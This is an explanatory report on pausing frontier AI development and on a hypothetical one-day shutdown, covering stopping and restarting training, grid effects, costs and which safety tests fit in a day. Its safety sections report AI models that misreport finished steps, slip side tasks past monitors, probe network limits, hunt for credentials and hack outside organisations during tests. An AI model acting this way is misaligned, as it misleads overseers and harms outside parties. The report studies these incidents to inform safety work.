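# Temporary pauses of AI development for safety work, and the case for and against a one-day shutdown

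## What a temporary pause is and what a one-day shutdown would cover

A temporary pause of AI development is a time-limited halt to a stated part of the work of building more capable AI systems. The usual reason is safety. A developer or a government wants time to test a model, repair its security or wait for evidence before the work continues. OpenAI has already paused part of its training, in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents attacked another company. Published proposals range from a few weeks at one company to ten years across the whole industry. A one-day shutdown, in which all the leading developers would stop for the same 24 hours, is at the very short end of that range. Whether it would do any good depends a lot on what the companies switch off.

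### From pretraining to daily use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Making one starts with pretraining, in which engineers run huge amounts of text and other data through an untrained neural network, which learns to predict what comes next. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that this stage can last months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Engineers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which let them restart a run after a fault and would also let them restart it after a pause.

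Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In the version Amodei described in 2024, human reviewers scored the attempts. The tasks now often involve tools, so a model still in training may be writing and running code. Internal tests and outside audits follow RL.

A company's own staff may then use the model before anyone else does, a stage called internal deployment that outsiders tend to forget. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, gives unusually detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent guessed that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the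 true figure was somewhat lower. The company's chart of code output has separate markers for when staff got Mythos Preview and when it was released.

Some models may have their most important uses inside the company that trained them and never be released. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, relays a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but didn't release it, and instead used it to generate training data for a smaller model and help score that model's outputs. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that the big laboratories were disappointed with their large training runs at the time, so this explanation for the missing release is uncertain. It is technically plausible, though, because large models cost more to run, and a company that can move most of the ability into a cheaper model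 has little reason to sell the expensive one.

Release gives customers access to a finished model. Running that model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it doesn't change the model. Pausing only training made more sense in 2023 than it does now, because finished models can now do research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

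The same kind of agent that did this safety research can also work on capabilities, meaning what models can do. In another Anthropic test, the model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speedup. Even so, a company could freeze every large training run and still use its finished models to work on the design of the next one.

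### Where the idea came from

The public argument began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

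On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the Institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He could point to a burst of government activity in the same twelve months, including the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act, though it is hard to know how much of that the letter caused.

Three years later one of the laboratories, Anthropic, took up part of the idea, writing in its June 2026 post that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. (Alignment means that a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend.) Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier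 did so too and everyone could verify it.

This commitment is weaker than it may sound, because it depends on what rivals do and on means of verification that do not exist yet, though Anthropic was proposing to help build them. The company had also loosened an older promise only months before. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, but said early in 2026 that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

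Employees of the competing companies followed on 28 July 2026 with a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to stop, or even to slow down yet. Zvi gives 1,224 names, and the programmer Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to one tally that Zvi quotes, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn, the signatories made up about 10% of the staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its laboratory DeepMind.

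The modest wording allowed people who want quite different things to sign. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. They share the view that no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if everyone had stopped.

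### Five choices that define a pause

Anyone who proposes a pause in AI development has to decide which activity stops, for how long, what triggers the stop, who takes part and what ends it.

The 2023 letter covered only the training of models above a certain level, and the Institute said it did not mean AI development in general. A laboratory could have complied while still selling GPT-4. An October 2026 proposal for a much longer pause would also stop training but not the use of existing models. More than two dozen researchers suggested that chipmakers switch to chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones, as two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Training would stop for perhaps ten years. This may leave a gap, because existing models can now help with research, though the chips could also be set up to run only approved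 models.

A pause can be triggered by a date or by a finding. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how frontier developers might stop together, ties the pause to evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. If one developer discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities, the developers pause. The paper notes that earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to evaluations, and it cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development after such a discovery. This kind of trigger gives everyone a reason to stop, but its reliability depends on the tests. A pause on a set date can begin without any discovery, so its start is not evidence of danger.

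The effect of a pause depends on who takes part, because of the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic says that one company can pause immediately, but that this mostly changes who is in the lead. To do more, a pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

How to end a pause may be the hardest choice. A fixed length is simple, but work resumes whether or not anybody has learned anything. The alternative is a restart condition, something that developers must show before they may go on. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence sets no length and requires both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe. Conditions that demanding could turn a temporary halt into a ban of unknown duration, which is what viemccoy fears when he writes of "endless unachievable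 gates to proceed". Anthropic adds that someone has to judge whether the conditions are met, a problem that a fixed length mostly avoids.

Unlike a pause, pacing slows the advance of capabilities without stopping the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to slow the rate of improvement so that risk prevention can keep up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". If work resumes at its old rate after a pause, a pause of *d* days delays all later progress by *d* days. Working at a fraction *k* of normal speed for *T* days causes a delay of (1 − *k*) × *T*. Ten days at 90% speed therefore cause the same delay as a one-day pause, and two years at 75% speed cause the same delay as the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter.

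In practice the two overlap, because a company can pace its work as a whole by pausing parts of it. In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay that also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues instead for a full pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* says that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small takes many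 years, more than any lead the United States has over China.

### The one-day shutdown

No person or organisation appears to have published a proposal for a one-day halt across the industry. The closest thing is probably *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online post about a pledge by researchers to walk out together if a trigger condition occurs. This differs from a shutdown in that employees, rather than companies, would stop the work.

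The case therefore needs a specification of its own, which belongs to no campaign or company. In what follows, "one-day shutdown" means this:

- Developers stop pretraining, RL and AI-run capabilities research. Public services continue, and so does safety work, including tests that need a running model.
- The halt lasts 24 hours and begins everywhere at the same announced moment.
- A date triggers it, with no incident or test result behind it.
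- All leading developers take part. The walkout post has a reasonable first list: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and, from China, Alibaba and DeepSeek.
- The clock ends it. There is no restart condition.

"Shutdown" is a slightly misleading word, since the data centres would stay on and most users would notice nothing. Some work would also be hard to classify. For instance, using RL to make a model refuse dangerous requests is both training and safety work. Participants would have to settle such cases beforehand.

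Two variants of the shutdown each change one choice. In the first, public services also stop, so chatbots and the paid APIs that other firms build on are unavailable for a day. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2026, when export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). In the second, only one company stops. Anthropic's objection to longer pauses, that a company pausing alone just changes who leads, has little force here. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and one day is about 1% of a three-month lead.

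A one-day shutdown could serve four purposes. It would free chips and staff for evaluations, and companies could use the time to fix security holes or a model's behaviour. It would also be a rehearsal, in which the companies would find out whether they can stop together at all, who gives the order and how rivals might check on each other. Anthropic and the July signatories both asked for tools to coordinate a slowdown, which someone will have to try out, though neither suggested a drill. Finally, a shutdown could send a public signal. Lifland wants a pause partly to "signal seriousness to China", but he has in mind a halt with no fixed end, and companies would give up much less by stopping for a day.

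These purposes call for different designs. A company can pause to test or repair its own models without its rivals joining and without publicity. A rehearsal requires rivals to take part but needs little public attention. As a signal, a shutdown that also turned off the chatbots would be by far the most visible version, but it is also the one that would burden people who have no part in building the models.

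## How a laboratory would stop and restart its work, and what a day costs

Large training runs often stop and restart, mostly because something breaks. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts. Hardware faults caused 78% of these interruptions. Thanks to automatic recovery, the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so Meta lost at most about five days. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, lost only 3% of the time over three months of training on 9,600 chips. That is nearly three days, so ByteDance lost more training time to ordinary breakdowns than it would have lost to a one-day halt.

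Newer chips have not changed this. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that training Solar Open, a Korean language model, on 504 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025 involved 224 multi-machine sessions over 73 days, about three a day. Some of these sessions may not have followed a fault, because people also interrupt runs on purpose to change the training settings or give the chips to another job. *MoFa* (2025) lists such interventions alongside hardware failures as ordinary reasons for a stop.

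A company can therefore easily stop one run for a day, but stopping all its capabilities work at once while its services and safety work continue is less routine.

### Stopping in the right order

The engineers would first need a list, probably a long one, of every running job, including pretraining, RL, the many small experiments and whatever the AI agents are doing. Any job missing from the list would keep running. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026 and learned of three unreleased models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. With runs this close together, a halt on almost any date would interrupt at least one.

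Engineers would next have to turn off automatic recovery. In the systems that *MoFa* describes, software detects a failed job, isolates the faulty part and starts the recovery. If an engineer stops a job without first turning that software off, it may register the stop as a failure and restart the job.

Then each run needs a checkpoint, which has to include the model, the running averages that the software uses to size each update, and the run's place in the data. All of this is too big to write to disk within a single training step, as *FFTrainer* (2025) explains, so engineers save it only at intervals. A run that breaks down has to repeat everything since the last save, but in a planned halt the engineers can save just before stopping, so there is nothing to repeat. The new file could be damaged or incomplete, so a careful team would keep the previous checkpoint and try loading the new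 one before switching anything off.

Pausing RL is messier because a model in the middle of a task may have files open on a virtual machine or a program half-written, and the model's checkpoint doesn't include these. The team can let the current attempts finish or throw them away. Throwing them away is quicker and wastes little computing, but it could harm training if the abandoned attempts are scored as failures and the model is trained on those scores.

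The agents doing capabilities research are probably the hardest to stop completely. An agent may have started jobs on other machines or scheduled some for the night, and these can run after its session ends. To be sure all the work had stopped, the company would have to withdraw these agents' access to chips and code while keeping it for agents that do safety research.

The one-day shutdown is also defined too narrowly to stop all AI-assisted capabilities research, since it covers only research run by AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up the work there mainly by assisting people, and much less by contributing on its own. On a narrow reading, staff could spend the day designing the next model with Claude's help and break no rule. A stricter version would bar capabilities researchers from using the company's models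 for those 24 hours. That would change their day much more, and the participants would have to agree on it in advance.

### Letting the power down slowly

When a chip stops computing, it stops drawing most of its power almost instantly. For an Nvidia H100 the drop is about 80%, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Power swings like this constantly during training, because thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results. It also swings whenever a job starts, stops or fails, as *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) notes.

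An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. If a large consumer suddenly stops drawing power, the power stations produce too much, their generators speed up, and the grid's frequency rises until control systems cut output. A sharp enough change in demand can also cause twisting vibrations that damage the generators' shafts.

The grid has suddenly lost large loads before. In July 2024 a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in the eastern United States led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts across some 25 to 30 substations, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) places the event in Northern Virginia and says the load disappeared within seconds. A one-day shutdown would look more like a series of events from 2025 and 2026, in which the customers themselves repeatedly took more than 1,000 megawatts of computing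 off the grid within seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, responded with a Level 3 alert.

If one laboratory has 200,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models), and each is assumed to draw one kilowatt, an 80% drop in their power use would remove roughly 160 megawatts of demand, about a tenth of the Virginia event. Seven developers of that size stopping in the same second would remove about 1,100 megawatts, though from several separate grids, since two of the seven are Chinese. The danger is greater where one site is very large. AI training campuses now range from 300 megawatts to a planned 10 gigawatts, and *From Barrier to Bridge* says that 2-gigawatt sites are already partly running.

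So the feature that makes the shutdown a shared event, the common starting moment, is also what makes it awkward for the grid. The fix is simple, at least on paper. The announced moment can be a deadline by which all training has stopped, and each company can shut down its jobs in batches over the hour before it, after warning the grid operator. Equipment can help as well. The *EasyRider* power supply spreads the 80% drop over tens of seconds, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists software controls, smoothing on the chips themselves and batteries in the racks. A company that goes on using its chips for safety tests and for answering customers will have a smaller drop to manage in the first place. (The remaining drop might also help rivals to check from outside that the halt is real.)

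### Starting again

To restart, the chips must connect to each other over the network before they can load the checkpoint. *FFTrainer* cites a measurement in which this first step took up to 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, with 2,048 chips. It takes longer with more chips. Replacement machines need several more minutes to fetch hundreds of gigabytes of data per chip. Each chip then loads its share of the model in tens of seconds.

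Meta's figures suggest that all this can still be fairly quick. *PHOENIX* (2026) models a training run as alternating between working stretches of average length *M* and disruptions of average length *C*, so the share of time spent training is *M* / (*M* + *C*). In the Llama 3 run, *M* + *C* was about 185 minutes. For the training share to exceed 90%, *C* had to be below about 19 minutes, including the time Meta spent repeating lost steps. A planned halt would lose no steps.

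But those were restarts of a single run, by a team that did several a day. After a company-wide halt, many runs would read their checkpoints from storage at once. The Solar Open team ran into a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 machines were running together. Tests on two to four machines had shown no problem. During saves and restarts, data moved at a fifth or less of the storage system's top speed while requests queued up. This is an argument for restarting runs one at a time, which the grid requires anyway. It also means that a small trial of the procedure might miss a bottleneck like this.

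Finally, the engineers have to check that the restored run behaves like the one they stopped. They can train for a few steps and compare the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, and the size of the training updates with the records from before the halt. ByteDance uses monitoring software to look for fivefold jumps in these numbers, because some faults produce no error message. ByteDance counted 5,948 of these silent failures in the three months on 9,600 chips, along with 38,236 failures that did produce an error message. By the time the numbers jump, the fault has already corrupted some of the training, so the team has to go back to an older checkpoint. A halt adds only one more occasion for this kind of fault, but someone should watch for it.

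### What an idle day costs

Suppose a laboratory leaves 200,000 accelerators idle for 24 hours. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, the lost time is worth 200,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $12 million. At $4, it would be worth about $19 million. If the restart leaves all the chips idle for another half hour, that adds $250,000 at the $2.50 rate.

For the one-day shutdown as specified, $12 million is probably too high for a laboratory of this size. Many of the chips would keep serving customers, and others could run safety tests that day. The company would also save some electricity, and its staff could still read, plan and analyse old results.

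Turning off the public services would cost far more. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. That figure is unaudited and extrapolates a recent short period to a full year. It works out to about $178 million a day, roughly 15 times the value of the idle chips in the example.

The actual loss from one day would likely be smaller than that, because people who pay by the month have already paid, and a business that pays by use may run its jobs the next day instead. But some customers might ask for refunds, and a few might question whether to depend on a supplier that chooses to shut down. The effect of those doubts is hard to measure, but for a company in a close race it could matter most.

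### How much progress a day gives up

One common measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows by 2^(1/*D*) − 1 in one day. METR used to estimate a doubling every seven months, but its January 2026 update found much faster growth in recent models, as the online post *METR Time Horizons* explains. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Anthropic's June 2026 post gave roughly four months.

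| Doubling time | Growth in one day | Effect on a 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.3% | 2 minutes |
| 4 months | 0.6% | 3.4 minutes |
| 89 days | 0.8% | 4.7 minutes |

On the fastest of these estimates, a model that would have managed 10-hour tasks on a given date instead manages tasks of 9 hours and 55 minutes, and catches up a day later. Even this assumes that the halt delays everything by a full day. If a run finishes a day late but the next team wasn't ready for it anyway, the halt doesn't delay the model.

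METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests that a one-day halt now gives up more progress than it used to. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A one-day halt at Anthropic in October 2026 would therefore have given up about as much progress as a two-day halt in 2024. The index and the time horizon are different measures, so simply doubling the percentages in the table would be wrong.

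The cause of the speed-up matters for the design of a halt. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. According to Infobae, METR guesses that about 80% of it comes from using AI in the research, though that number is very uncertain. If that guess is right, AI help accounts for 0.8 of the increase in pace from 1 to 2. Anthropic would then lose roughly 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of a day's progress, if it kept all its training runs going but did without AI help for the day. The narrow reading of "AI-run research", which leaves assistants on, would preserve much of that 40%, so a company that wanted to comply while losing little progress would have a strong reason to prefer it.

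METR's figure is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and METR thinks it may overstate progress on messier work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The baseline years may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions to mean that the case for a speed-up is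 stronger than the public version. He may be right, since METR reached its conclusion after seeing the redacted evidence, but some of METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret it.

Other evidence also suggests that AI makes researchers more productive, but doesn't establish by how much. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regards as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, he calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If he is right, a researcher who goes without coding agents for a day loses at least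 half a day's work.

### If the chatbots stop too

Most of the evidence on sudden loss of access comes from Italy. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban in late April. Economists used time-stamped records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries over the same days. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, so a change in Italy alone is probably due to the ban.

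The first result came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which studied more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. The 50% refers only to software releases, meaning finished versions that others can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a given day about 2.4% of these users made a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Total activity did not change measurably, and users without an affiliation showed no effect.

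A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared four working days before the ban with four after it for more than 36,000 users, and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. This might be because ChatGPT in 2023 made a lot of programming mistakes that beginners couldn't spot, or because it distracted them.

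Losing access did hurt productivity over a longer period. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. The loss of ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%, and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The four-day study is the better guide to a one-day shutdown, and it found that programmers in 2023 coped on the whole.

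During the ban, though, they could still use rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped within days. If all the leading companies turned off their services, a VPN wouldn't help, and people would have few alternatives beyond models they run on their own machines or rent from smaller firms.

Programmers also rely on AI for much more now. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI. It finds that successive AI tools, up to autonomous coding agents, together raised the number of saved changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. If losing the tools reversed these gains, the developers who use them would save 64% fewer changes and make 23% fewer releases. A one-day shutdown would probably reduce releases by less than that, because teams could publish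 them a day later.

Outages offer more recent but weaker evidence. Ookla, which analyses reports from the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports six such days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Claude's users have therefore often lost access to it, at least for part of a day. After an outage on 24 February, a startup founder claimed a "90% productivity drop in Silicon Valley", according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*, but nobody measured it.

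An announced halt should do less harm than an outage of the same length, since people can finish urgent work the day before. That holds for programmers, who are the subject of all these studies. A helpline or clinic that uses a chatbot in its daily work would need a backup, because it has to handle emergencies as they happen.

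## Which safety tests and repairs fit into a day

Anthropic has tried to fit a safety review into 24 hours. In 2026, before staff could use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, the company kept the first usable version away from its internal coding tools for a day and let only a small group test it. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked good. According to the model's system card (the safety report published with it), people from the teams for alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel.

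The research leaders then received a single recommendation to go ahead, and they lifted the block. The checks had found no evidence that the model had consistent goals at odds with the company's. They had found that it sometimes made up steps it claimed to have completed, and that it was better than its predecessor at doing a side task without a monitor noticing. The most worrying behaviour Anthropic eventually saw in this model appeared only after that day, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

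The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this review an important detail that others had overlooked. The review is probably the best available evidence of what a day of testing can do.

How long a piece of safety work takes depends mostly on whether people can split it up. A thousand short conversations can run at once on a thousand chips. But a task that takes an agent three days will take three days however many chips are free, and extra chips don't help a person read a strange transcript faster to decide whether it is dangerous.

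### Work that takes hours

Automated evaluations are the easiest to fit into a day. The testers start with a checkpoint and a list of situations. One AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, the model under test responds, and another model scores the result. Anthropic's standard version has about 1,150 situations and 2,300 sessions per model, and scores each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. This produces a table of scores and many transcripts that someone should read. The checks Anthropic ran in its 24 hours included a larger version of this audit and a replay of a week of real requests from the company's coding agents. The replay can take less than a week because the sessions can run in parallel.

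These tests are weakest at detecting rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. During its training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. At that rate, testers would have a 68% chance of seeing the behaviour in 2,300 sessions and would need about 6,000 for a 95% chance. Clearly dishonest behaviour by earlier versions in internal use was much rarer, at under 0.0002% of responses. If it occurred in exactly 0.0002% of sessions, testers would need about 1.5 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Real audits may do better, since testers choose situations where a model is more likely to misbehave.

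The laboratory in the earlier example could use its 200,000 idle chips to run 1.5 million sessions in seven and a half hours. This assumes that each session keeps one chip busy for an hour, which is probably too high. But people would have to read whatever the scoring model flagged. If it wrongly flagged one session in a thousand, there would be 1,500 false alarms. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 250 hours, or a full working day for about 31 people, and more chips would not reduce that time.

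Some automated tests finish quickly but give inconclusive results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, includes a test of how well an AI agent can run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk from manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Measuring the model's effect on real people would require a trial with human participants.

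Engineers can also check the known parts of their test environments within hours. They start with a list of the machines that run agents and what each agent is supposed to reach. From those machines, they try to connect to the open internet and to the company's own code, then close any connection that shouldn't have worked. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes one of the 2026 incidents, in which a misconfigured test let Meta's model Muse onto the internet, where it hacked another company. Checking connections this way might have prevented it. Finding machines that are missing from the list is harder and could take far longer than a day.

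Changing credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system) follows the same pattern. Issuing a new key takes minutes, but finding every program that uses the old one is slow, and any program that is missed will stop working when the old key does. A halt makes this a bit easier, since a job that isn't running can't fail halfway through. A sensible target for one day would be the keys that AI agents can reach. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes searched the resources it could reach for login details when it had none for a tool it needed.

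Misuse classifiers are separate programs that watch for dangerous requests and block them, and some changes to them take longer than others. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, an online commentary on an earlier release, gives the nearest thing to a measured time. Anthropic had planned to alter requests or steer the model without telling the user in a narrow set of cases involving frontier model development. After a strong negative reaction, according to the commentary, the company fixed this within 48 hours, so that users could always see when a weaker model had taken over. That fix changed what happened after the classifier reacted. Teaching a classifier to recognise a new kind of attack takes more work, because the team has to collect examples, retrain it and check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests. The classifiers for Fable 5.1 still blocked some harmless requests,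 even after an update that reduced the number.

The last task that takes only hours is a drill of the shutdown and its chain of command. Someone gives the order, others time the response, and the company learns which jobs kept running. This has been measured, though at an organisation much smaller than a frontier laboratory.

### Work that takes days

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs in total. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff began investigating what the agent had done within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

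AISI took much longer to understand what had happened. Over the following "hours and days", it scanned the transcripts of all the runs with software and had experts analyse them by hand. It found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people, starting on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, a week after it stopped the runs. The 35-page technical report listed five possible contributing factors, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. Even then, AISI could not say when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world, and it was still working out the scope of an outside review by METR.

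A day of checks beforehand would probably have caught some of the causes. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. Someone could have noticed all this in an afternoon, though building the monitoring would have taken longer. Correcting the instructions would not have been enough. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some agents overstepped even where they could have completed the task as intended.

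The 122 runs are few compared with the 141,000 evaluation runs that Anthropic had reviewed before it announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Software can scan that many transcripts in parallel, but each alarming one adds to what people have to read.

Expert red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful, can last from hours to weeks, depending on how broad the question is. In the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, security specialists used red-teaming to test whether the model would smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or steal the company's most important encryption keys. It refused, even under pressure. These are narrow questions, and a specialist can make a fair number of attempts in a day.

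Tests for dangerous knowledge can take longer than a day. In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. He postponed the launch for more tests. It took almost a week to conclude that the model was less capable than the team had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The tests covered only one question about one model, and a 24-hour limit would have ended them with most of the work still to do.

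The limits of the Mythos Preview review also suggest that safety testing takes days. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't tested the model hard enough on long agent tasks, the tasks that worried it most. The automated auditor has trouble simulating very long tasks convincingly. Only a small group had access to the model, so it was exposed to fewer kinds of situations than it would be in daily use. The deadline also hurt the review somewhat by encouraging people to concentrate on the most blatant failures. A one-day shutdown would impose the same deadline on every company at once.

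### Work that takes weeks or months

Trials with human participants are the clearest example of safety work that takes more than a day. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

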